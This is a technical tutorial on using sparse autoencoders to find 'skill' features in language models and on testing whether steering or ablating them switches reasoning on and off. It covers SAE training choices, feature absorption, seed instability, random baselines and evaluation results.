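# Finding skill features in language models with sparse autoencoders, and testing whether they work as on-off switches

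## What skill features are and what an on-off switch would have to do

A language model is a program that continues a piece of text, one fragment at a time, by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what those numbers mean and how they produce the text. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned set called a dictionary.

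Many features seem to stand for a subject, such as cooking. Others, called skill features, seem to stand for something the model can do, such as working through a problem in steps or checking its answer for mistakes. A researcher can add or remove a feature while the model is running, so a skill feature might work as an on-off switch for the skill. But it is hard to know whether the feature controls the reasoning itself or only the style of the answer, its opening words, or the decision to start reasoning.

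### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's vector to another's. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately.

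Neither part overwrites the vector. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in:

vector after this layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

At any depth, then, a token's vector is its starting value plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and is the only way information passes between layers. Whatever one layer adds stays until a later layer cancels it. The vector can be hundreds of numbers long in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

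After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every possible next token, picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again on the longer text. A small change at the start of an answer can therefore alter everything that follows.

An activation is the vector at one layer of a model for one token. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can add a vector to an activation, and the later layers will process it along with the rest. People call this steering, and the added vector a steering vector. Steering is easy to do, but the later layers are non-linear, so doubling the steering vector may produce much more or much less than double the change in the output.

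### Why researchers look for directions

The obvious place to look for meaning is a single neuron, one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes what a good case would look like. A neuron could fairly be called the blue neuron if its value was high whenever the word "blue" appeared and close to zero otherwise, and if changing that value by hand moved the output towards or away from blue things.

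Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several things with no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of one neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. It would be nearly useless as a switch, because turning it up to get more city names would also produce more dates and code.

The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that a space with *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore give every concept its own direction, with some overlap between directions.

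Representing more concepts than there are dimensions can cause interference. Suppose a network represents five concepts in two dimensions, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. (The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learn this arrangement when the concepts are rare enough.) If only one concept is present, at strength 1, measuring along either neighbouring direction gives about 0.31, the cosine of 72 degrees, and measuring along either far direction gives about −0.81. The negative readings do little harm because a common non-linear function sets negative numbers to zero. The 0.31 remains as interference unless the network filters it out.

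This works as long as concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. Concepts in text are presumably sparse, since most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects. Each neuron then contributes to several concepts' directions, so it looks polysemantic.

For large language models, this is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need. Some researchers argued in late 2026 that individual neurons are mostly monosemantic.

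Superposition also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The classic example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, lists later examples, including directions for place and time and one that separates true statements from false ones.

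In its strong form the hypothesis says that an activation *h* is roughly a weighted sum,

*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + *a*₃*d*₃ + …

where each *d* is the direction of one concept and each *a* is the amount of that concept present. The weak form says only that some concepts work this way, and there are known exceptions. Linearity does not seem to cost much capacity. By the mathematical analysis in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of concepts can be exponential in the number of neurons even if later layers must also read them out linearly.

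Under the hypothesis, a concept's direction can be used both to read the concept and to write it. Reading means projecting the activation onto the direction (multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products). Writing means adding some multiple of the direction to the activation. An SAE feature has a separate part for each job. Its encoder measures how active the feature is, and its decoder direction is the vector the feature contributes when it is active. Using a feature as a switch assumes that both parts deal with the same concept, which has to be checked for each feature. A feature can detect step-by-step reasoning very well and still do nothing useful when someone adds its decoder direction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) makes the same point about labels, that a label can fit what a feature responds to without being a claim about what happens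 when someone changes the feature.

### Topics, behaviours and skills

*Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values track the presence or absence of a single concept. These concepts can be of very different kinds, and the kind matters a good deal when a feature is used as a switch.

A topic feature tracks what the text is about. A cooking feature is active on recipes, and turning it up should bring food into the conversation. A behaviour feature tracks something the model does in its reply, such as declining a request. A skill feature is meant to track an operation the model performs on the content, such as adding up a shopping bill. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), for example, the skills for mathematics are reasoning primitives like symbolic derivation.

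A skill differs from a behaviour in practice because it can be done incorrectly. A model refuses a request just by writing a refusal, but to add up a bill it has to get the total right, not only write "adding these up". Some cases are hard to classify. Backtracking, for example, is a behaviour if it means writing "wait, that can't be right", and a skill if it means finding the faulty step. Much of the disagreement about skill features comes from such cases.

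Researchers were looking for skills inside language models before the current work on SAEs. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) looked for single neurons in RoBERTa, an earlier language model, whose activity predicted the right label in a classification task, such as whether a film review was positive. They called these skill neurons, and found that adding noise to them hurt performance more than adding it to random neurons. They used "skill" narrowly, to mean sorting texts into a few known classes, and did not try to make a model reason by turning a neuron up.

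### Starting to reason and carrying it out

Models often do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the answer. A base model, which has had only its initial training on large amounts of text, may write a chain of thought if prompted to. A reasoning model has had further training to write long ones.

A model asked for 38 + 47 can answer "85" immediately, or it can write out the steps, adding 8 and 7 to get 15, writing down the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 4 and 1 to get 8. A reasoning mode is the state in which the model writes out the steps. The computation that adds 8 and 7 and carries the 1 is part of the reasoning procedure.

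A feature could control the mode without taking part in the procedure. Turning it on would make the model start writing steps, and mechanisms the model already had would then do the carrying. Accuracy could rise a great deal, because the model can read its intermediate results back from the text it has written. Even a large jump in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the feature controls the mode or the procedure.

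Research groups frame the problem in slightly different ways. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, look for features that trigger reasoning when the prompt asks for a direct answer and the model has not yet written any steps. They contrast this with earlier work on controlling reasoning already under way. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, separate the mechanisms of reasoning (the "what"), which are single operations such as verifying an intermediate result, backtracking or setting a subgoal, from the rule that decides when to use each one (the "when"). This distinction still leaves some ambiguity, because a vector that makes a model begin a verification may switch on only the start of it, while the actual comparison of numbers happens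 elsewhere.

A feature that seems to represent a skill may only detect a word that often accompanies it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature that mainly detects the word "wait". Reasoning texts are full of that word, so the feature would separate them neatly from other texts. Steering with it could also make the model write "wait" more often and change the style of what follows. Neither result would show that the feature represents reflection.

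In principle, removing the feature halfway through a sum could tell these possibilities apart. If the model gets the next carry wrong, the feature probably has some part in the procedure. If the model skips the remaining steps and gives an answer, the feature looks more like a control for whether the model works step by step. If only the phrase "let me see" disappears and the sum comes out the same, the feature affected only the wording.

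### Five tests of a switch

A reliable on-off switch for a skill would have to work like a light switch. Turning it on should make the model use the skill, and turning it off should make the model stop. The model's other skills should not change either way. The switch should also work consistently, and if it is adjustable, turning it up should strengthen the skill.

The first requirement is sufficiency, meaning that switching the feature on produces the behaviour where it would otherwise be missing. (Barez and colleagues use the term in a stricter sense. They hold everything outside the chosen component at reference values and measure how much of the behaviour survives, a demanding test for a single feature.) *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) measures sufficiency at values that the feature takes on natural inputs. Pushing the feature much harder may still produce the behaviour, but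 this is weak evidence about how the model uses the feature without intervention.

A feature is necessary for a behaviour if switching the feature off removes the behaviour. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes the feature's contribution, or its direction, from the activations. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of the original performance lost after ablation. If a model checks its work on 80 out of 100 problems before ablation and on 20 after, the score is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75.

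A feature can be sufficient for a skill without being necessary, because other pathways may produce the same skill, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains. A failed necessity test is also hard to interpret, because ablating one feature can understate its role. According to *Many Are My Names* (2026), other features may carry the same information, and the model may recover what is missing from another token.

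Specificity means that changing a feature affects little besides the target behaviour. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours. If a feature shifts checking by 0.6, and shifts refusals and answer length by 0.1 each, its specificity is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The score depends on which controls are chosen, because it doesn't count side effects that nobody measured.

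An on-off switch would also have to work consistently across prompts, including different wordings of the same request. An average can hide inconsistency. A feature that raises a score by 3 points on 70 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on another 30 has an average effect of +1.5 points, even though it works backwards on 30% of the prompts. For this reason, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the share of prompts on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

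The last test is whether the behaviour responds predictably to the feature's strength. Ideally, strengthening the feature increases the behaviour, up to some known limit. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes responses that depart from this ideal. In one, moderate strengths worsen performance, and high strengths shift the model into a new pattern of behaviour. In another, extra strength suppresses the usual behaviour without replacing it.

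A feature can be sufficient to trigger a skill but barely necessary for it. Suppose, as an invented example, that an SAE contains a "check your work" feature, active on phrases like "let me check that". Without intervention, the model checks its answer on 10 out of 100 arithmetic problems. With the feature switched on, it checks its answer on 90, so the feature clearly passes the sufficiency test. Next, the researchers ask for a check in the prompt, and the model checks its answer on 92 problems. When they ablate the feature and keep the same prompt, it still does so on 88. The necessity score is 1 − 88/92, or about 0.04. The feature can start a check, but the model evidently has other ways to start one.

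Suppose someone reads the 90 checks and finds that a typical one is "Let me check: 17 × 6 = 112. Yes, that's right." The correct product is 102. On these 90 answers, the feature passed the test for sufficiency if the behaviour being tested was writing a check, but failed if it was the model catching its own mistakes.

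## Training or choosing a sparse autoencoder

The features in a dictionary depend on how the SAE was trained, and only those features can work as switches. Researchers who download a trained SAE also accept its developers' choices of layer, size and training text.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths z, and then turns z back into an approximation of x:

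z = φ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. Multiplying it by x takes the dot product of the activation x with each row, the bias b_enc shifts each result, and the function φ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder matrix W_dec has one column for each feature, called that feature's decoder direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, sums the results, and adds b_dec, a vector that is the same for every token.

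An SAE usually has many more features than the activation has numbers. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make this quantity small on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. S(z) measures how much of the dictionary is in use, and λ sets the weight of this term. Nobody labels the features in advance. Researchers hope that the best way to reconstruct activations from a few features is for each feature to represent one of the model's own concepts.

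A two-dimensional example shows what the sparsity term does. The dictionary has three features, with directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and neither has biases. For the activation x = (1.2, 1.6), the readings are 1.2 for d1, 1.6 for d2, and 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 = 2 for d3.

If φ keeps only the largest reading, the reconstruction is 2·d3 = (1.2, 1.6), which equals the input. If φ keeps all three, the reconstruction is (1.2, 0) + (0, 1.6) + (1.2, 1.6) = (2.4, 3.2). This is twice the input because the directions overlap, so the sum includes the same content twice. The squared error is 4, the same as if the SAE had returned zero.

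But keeping just d1 and d2 also rebuilds x exactly, so the reconstruction can't show whether x contains one concept or two. The sparsity term favours d3, because it penalises one active feature less than two. If d1 stood for doing arithmetic, d2 for checking and d3 for checking arithmetic, the SAE would activate d3 and leave the general checking feature at zero, even if the model itself represented arithmetic and checking separately.

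### L1, TopK and JumpReLU

The common types of SAE differ mainly in how they force most strengths to zero, and the differences matter most for weak features.

An L1 SAE sets negative readings to zero and uses the sum of the strengths as S(z). Penalising this sum lowers every strength, including the correct ones. Suppose only one concept is present, with strength a, and the SAE has a feature pointing exactly along it. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the best z is a − λ/2. Weak concepts therefore lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 2 gets a reading of 1.8, one of strength 0.3 gets 0.1, and anything below 0.2 gets zero.

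*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* measures this shrinkage in a toy model. Refitting the active features' strengths, while keeping the same features active, raised the strengths by 22.5% in the L1 SAE and lowered them by 0.05% in a TopK SAE.

A TopK SAE keeps the K largest readings and sets the rest to zero. It puts no penalty on the readings it keeps, so it doesn't shrink them, but it loses a weak feature whenever K others are stronger. K is also the same for every token, whether the token is a comma or a key step in a proof. A variant called BatchTopK sets the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so that some can use more features than others. Features that stop making the top K get no training signal and can die, so trainers usually add a second loss term to revive them.

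In a JumpReLU SAE, every feature has its own learned threshold. Readings below the threshold become zero, and readings above it pass through unchanged. S(z) is the number of active features, known as L0. A weak feature can keep its full strength even when many others are active, as long as it clears its own threshold. Training is more awkward because the number of active features jumps as a threshold moves, so there is no ordinary gradient and the trainer has to use an approximation. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) found JumpReLU slightly better than the alternatives at combining sparsity with accuracy.

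The number of features allowed to be active at once may matter more than the type of SAE. In the toy model of *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, where the true concepts are known, a TopK SAE with 4 active features found all 22 concepts that the model represented well. With 13 active features, its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower, but it found only 11% of those concepts. The extra active features gave it more ways to rebuild the same activation from wrong directions.

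### Layer, dictionary size and training text

Each SAE usually covers one layer, so the choice of layer limits which features it can find. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) tracked features that are active on many tokens through the layers of Gemma 2 2B. Those in early layers represented structure, such as the position in a sentence, those in middle layers were tied to meaning, and those in the last layers promoted particular output tokens. If skill features follow the same pattern, a "checking" feature from a late layer is more likely to just control whether the model writes "wait". That is one reason to start in the middle of a model, though most researchers try several layers.

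A larger dictionary reconstructs the model's activations better and can represent rarer concepts. It also tends to split broad concepts into several features, which makes it harder to switch a skill on or off with a single feature.

An SAE is less likely to learn a feature for a concept that is rare in its training text, because representing that concept does little to reduce the average error. Backtracking, for example, is rare on ordinary web pages but common in the output of reasoning models. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that training on real replies from chat models made SAE features better at detecting harmful requests. Their team's earlier SAEs for chat models were trained on web text formatted as user messages, with no model replies. Finetuning an existing SAE on chat data worked about as well as training a new one.

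Training an SAE only on step-by-step reasoning could leave the reasoning mode out of its dictionary. Whatever those texts have in common is nearly constant, so the fixed vector b_dec, which isn't a feature, can represent it. Mixing in texts that answer directly would make the reasoning mode vary across the training data, so a fixed vector could no longer capture it.

### Tokens or whole steps

Most SAEs work on one token at a time, but checking a result or setting a subgoal takes many tokens. The simplest fix is to train on activations averaged over a longer stretch of text. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) does this for reasoning prompts in GPT-2 Medium, with a dictionary of only 256 features, 13 of them active per prompt. Venhoff and colleagues used a sentence-level SAE to sort reasoning into 15 categories. Averaging makes it harder to tell when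 something happens, which is a drawback if the switch has to act at a particular token.

*Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE to reconstruct the text of a reasoning step instead of an activation. One transformer reads the question, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses the result into a sparse list of features. A second transformer reconstructs the current step from those features, the question and the earlier steps. Because it can copy details such as numbers from the earlier steps, the features in principle hold only what is new in the current step.

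A small classifier using the step-level features predicted whether a step in a grade-school maths solution was correct with 79% to 81% accuracy. The best token-level SAE reached 74%, and always guessing the more common answer gave 70%. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the token-level SAE was slightly ahead, at 87% against 83% and 86% for the step-level features. The step-level features had their biggest lead in predicting a step's length and first token, which is unsurprising because they are trained to reproduce the step's text.

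Yang and colleagues made both transformers by further training copies of a small model (Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama 3.2 1B). Changing a feature changes what the new decoder writes, so the features are also not switches for the original model in the usual sense. Changing them doesn't show whether the original model has a matching direction in its residual stream.

### Released dictionaries

Training an SAE on a small model no longer takes much compute. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single high-end GPU, using 500 million tokens of web text. SAEs for large models take far more compute, and many projects start from a released SAE.

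Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues report that every layer has SAEs for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, with about 16,000 or 256,000 features and a target of 10 or 100 active features per token. Four depths in each model have more options, including residual-stream SAEs with a million features. Each SAE also has a version finetuned on chats for the instruction-tuned model. The company Goodfire has released SAEs for a single layer in each of two Meta Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

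When testing whether a feature works as a switch, it helps to have SAEs of several sizes for the same layer, to check whether the feature splits in a larger one. A "backtracking" feature in an SAE with 16,000 features might split into five in an SAE with 256,000, so the choice of SAE would affect what the experiment tests.

### Measuring quality

The most common score is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than always returning the average activation.

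Explained variance treats every direction alike, although some affect the model's output much more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the original activation with the reconstruction, run the rest of the model, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the reconstruction, and 7.0 with the activation set to zero. The reconstruction increases the loss by 0.2, and the "loss recovered" is (7.0 − 2.2)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 96%. A high percentage is easy to reach because setting the activation to zero damages the model so badly. The score is also an average over ordinary text, so an SAE could lose information that reasoning depends on and still score well.

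Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an SAE has found the right features. They invented 3,200 concept directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built artificial activations by adding up about 20 of them at a time. Some concepts were common and others very rare, as in real text. They then trained four kinds of SAE on these activations, with the right number of features and the right sparsity. All four had an explained variance of 0.71. TopK found 43% of the true directions and the other three kinds found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common concepts.

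The test is artificial, and TopK did far better (99.9%) when all concepts were equally common. But the bias towards common concepts is a problem for anyone looking for skills, which may be rare in the training text. Ma and colleagues raise a further concern by proving that sparsity can favour word cues over patterns spread across many directions.

The SAEBench benchmark scores SAEs on eight kinds of test, including how well single features detect known concepts. According to *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, SAEBench results for more than 200 SAEs show that those with better scores on the usual training measures do not reliably perform better in practice. McDougall and colleagues note that researchers still do not agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

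### Split and absorbed features

A broad feature often breaks into narrower ones as the SAE's dictionary grows, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE might have one feature for checking work, while a large one might have separate features for checking sums, units and code. Turning on one of these narrower features would produce only part of the skill, and ablating one would leave the others in place.

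Researchers measure splitting using a word's first letter, because the correct answer is known for every word. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers find the feature that best predicts whether a word starts with, say, L, and then let a classifier use additional features as well. If the classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines misses with false alarms, improves by more than 0.03, they count the concept as split.

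Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Activating both on "lion" is redundant, so the SAE can use one fewer active feature by building the L direction into the "lion" feature and leaving the L feature at zero on that word. The L feature still activates on "lamp", "letter" and "lemon", so it appears to work unless a researcher tests it on "lion". The same thing happened to d1 and d2 in the numerical example, where x had a component of 1.2 along d1 but only d3 was active.

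*A is for Absorption* (2024) documents the effect in Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release. The feature for words starting with L failed to activate on some of them, and a more specific feature carried the first-letter information that the model used. No SAE matched a linear classifier at identifying first letters. The features were cleanest when roughly 25 to 100 were active per token, but tuning such settings only partly removed the problem.

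A skill feature with such holes would cause trouble in both directions. If the general checking feature is silent on arithmetic because a narrower one has absorbed it, ablating the general feature there will do nothing, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need it. Adding the general feature's direction may still work, since the decoder direction exists whether or not the feature was active. (There are also features that match a true direction almost perfectly and never become active at all.)

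Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to fix absorption by training nested dictionaries together. The first few thousand features, for example, have to give a decent reconstruction on their own, so a general feature in the small dictionary can't rely on a specific one that exists only in the large dictionary. Smith and colleagues thought this method had brought substantial progress on absorption, and Gemma Scope 2 uses it, but McDougall and colleagues list whether it helps with splitting as an open question.

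### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns depend partly on its seed, the setting that determines the random numbers training starts from. The seed would hardly matter if SAEs found the model's true concepts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In Pythia 160M, a small research model, 42% of 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, 30% of 131,000 were shared.

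Adding more seeds only slowly increased the share of features found in more than one SAE. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. TopK SAEs, which have less shrinkage than L1 SAEs, also agreed with one another less.

Many features that appeared with only one seed had good explanations. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. So a sensible label doesn't show that a feature would appear again with a different seed.

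Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features come back. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few features were near that average. Most came back almost every time, and a smaller group almost never did. (The overlap is higher than in the study by Paulo and Belrose partly because the dictionaries are smaller, and the matching rule looks only at decoder directions.)

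The unstable features were mostly about the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable features. They were also less important, since removing a random set of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The larger number was meant to compensate for the unstable features' lower activity.

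Features that matter to the model are more likely to reappear across training runs, which is mildly encouraging for finding skill features. But repeatability does little to separate skill features from others, because the stable group also includes detectors for single words. A feature for "wait", for example, could reappear in every run.

An unstable feature also isn't necessarily noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different SAEs spanned much the same subspace, meaning that their directions were different combinations of the same few underlying ones. Similarly, a location can be described fully using either north and east or north-east and south-east, and neither pair of axes is more correct. If a skill such as backtracking occupies several dimensions, each SAE could yield a different "backtracking feature". A researcher could check for this by repeating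 the experiment with an SAE trained from another seed. Gemma Scope 2 includes extra seeds for one configuration at each of its four main depths.

### Features that are almost always active

Some features are active on 10% to 50% of all tokens. They are hard to label, but they seem to reflect something in the model rather than a by-product of training. Sun and colleagues removed the subspace of these features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few frequently active features. When they instead removed the subspace of an equal number of ordinary features, the new SAE learned the frequently active ones again.

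Many of these features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, because feature strengths can't be negative and the SAE needs one feature for each direction along a line. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others influence how certain the model is about the next token, without favouring any particular token.

The most relevant features for switches are those whose meaning depends on the text. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered with such pairs and asked another language model which member of the pair the continuation resembled. The judge was unsure 2% to 5% of the time when given examples from the same article, but 53% to 80% of the time when the examples came from other articles. Such a feature might look like a reliable switch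 on one maths problem and do something unrelated on the next.

McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent features that can remove every feature active on more than 10% of tokens. This makes the dictionary easier to read, but if Sun and colleagues are right, the signals those features captured remain in the model, and the SAE must either spread them over other features or leave them out. A reasoning mode could be such a signal, since it presumably stays on throughout a chain of thought.

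### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even good SAEs miss part of the activation. Korznikov and colleagues' best SAEs for the middle of Gemma 2 2B explained about 85% of the variance with 160 features active. The missing 15% or so may be important.

Smith and colleagues measured how much information an SAE loses about one concept, harmful intent in a user's request. They trained one linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a single direction, on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions. On familiar kinds of prompts, the probe trained on reconstructions scored only 0.0018 lower, on a scale where 1 is perfect. On prompts from new sources, with new tricks for disguising the request, it scored 0.048 lower, so the SAE had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

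If a researcher turns a feature up in a switching experiment and feeds the model the whole reconstruction, the model receives both the change and the reconstruction error. It might stop reasoning because of the error alone. Comparing with an unedited reconstruction would reveal this, and adding only the feature's direction to the original activation avoids the problem.

### Random baselines

Among 70,000 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built SAEs that could not learn properly. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder directions in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

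Korznikov and colleagues gave these SAEs the same tests as fully trained ones. In the detection test, a classifier used a single feature to identify a concept such as a profession or a programming language. In the editing test, they changed features to alter one fact without altering others, for example to change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan while keeping French as its output for the language Parisians speak. The table shows their results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

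| SAE | Explained variance | Detection with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing would score 0.50 on detection, so most of the apparent success doesn't require learned directions. Soft-frozen features were almost as easy to label as fully trained ones, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90. Heap and colleagues had already shown in 2025 that SAEs can produce plausible features even for an untrained transformer with random weights.

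The soft-frozen result is less damning than it looks, because each feature still had quite a lot of room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 in any direction perpendicular to that starting point, and in 2,304 dimensions almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to a random vector. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a minimum similarity of 0.95, which reduces that component to about 0.31, but the editing score fell only to 0.68. This supports their view that the test is too easy to pass.

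Across three layers in two models, fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on detection and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the tests, not a rejection of SAEs. For a skill feature, the natural control would be to search a frozen SAE in the same way and steer with its best "reasoning feature". If that works about as well as the feature from the trained SAE, the success comes from having many directions to pick from.

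### Google DeepMind's negative results and the replies

By 2025 researchers had put a great deal of work into SAEs. Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether SAEs were useful in practice, so they tested them on detecting harmful requests, including disguised ones. The training set had about 4,000 prompts. The final test used different sources and disguises, and included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as requests for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction.

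An ordinary linear probe on the activations did better on the new prompts than classifiers built on SAE features, scoring above 0.999. The researchers had expected SAEs to do well there, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should have less chance to pick up accidental patterns in its training data. The best single SAE feature could not even fit the training set. A classifier with about 20 features did fit it and also did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. Finetuning the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap.

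The team decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. It also cited other negative results, including work by Wu and colleagues on steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about classifiers at the same time. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about that project, reports that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers found a strong enough baseline.

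Some researchers replied that this result was only partly about SAEs. If a simple probe solves a task almost perfectly, the task was easier than people had thought, and no interpretability method could have done much better. The result would then count against expectations for interpretability as a whole. Faults such as poor reconstruction would be better reasons to doubt SAEs in particular. Smith and colleagues were unsure how to explain the failure. Harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model, so even a perfect SAE might have no single feature for it. They also mention an Anthropic study of biology-related misuse, which found a slight advantage for SAE features when the classifier could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt.

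The other main defence of SAEs is that they can find things nobody was looking for, because unlike linear probes they don't need labelled examples of a known concept. In the same project, Smith and colleagues found that one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was a detector for question marks. It stood out because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training the final probes, which probably made the probes look better too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws with simple methods that don't use SAEs, so even here SAEs may only be more convenient.

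Searching for skill features is closer to discovery than to classification. Someone who already has a hundred examples of backtracking can compute a direction from them without an SAE, and the negative results suggest that this direction would often be the better detector. An SAE is more useful when the skills are not known in advance, or when the known direction mixes several things that the SAE might separate. Google DeepMind has continued to use SAEs for this kind of exploration. It released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, although *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* acknowledges that the team had by then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

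## Shortlisting candidate skill features

A dictionary of 16,000 or 65,000 features is too large to inspect manually, so researchers rank the features automatically and keep the top few dozen or few hundred. Every ranking relies on a guess about how a skill feature differs from the rest. For example, a reasoning feature might be more active on reasoning than on other text, be active around words like "wait", or make the model more likely to write such words.

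### Comparing text with and without the skill

The most common method is to contrast texts that involve the skill with texts that don't. Researchers run the model on both and keep the features whose activity differs most between them. Ma and colleagues did this for reasoning in general. Their reasoning texts were chains of thought for hard maths problems or general questions, and their other texts were mostly ordinary web pages. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activity in each piece.

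They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (mean on reasoning texts − mean on other texts) / pooled standard deviation

The pooled standard deviation is the typical spread within a group. Suppose a feature's highest strength averages 2.0 on reasoning texts and 1.2 on the others, with a pooled standard deviation of 0.8. Then d = (2.0 − 1.2)/0.8 = 1.0. If the pooled standard deviation were 4, the same gap would give a d of 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

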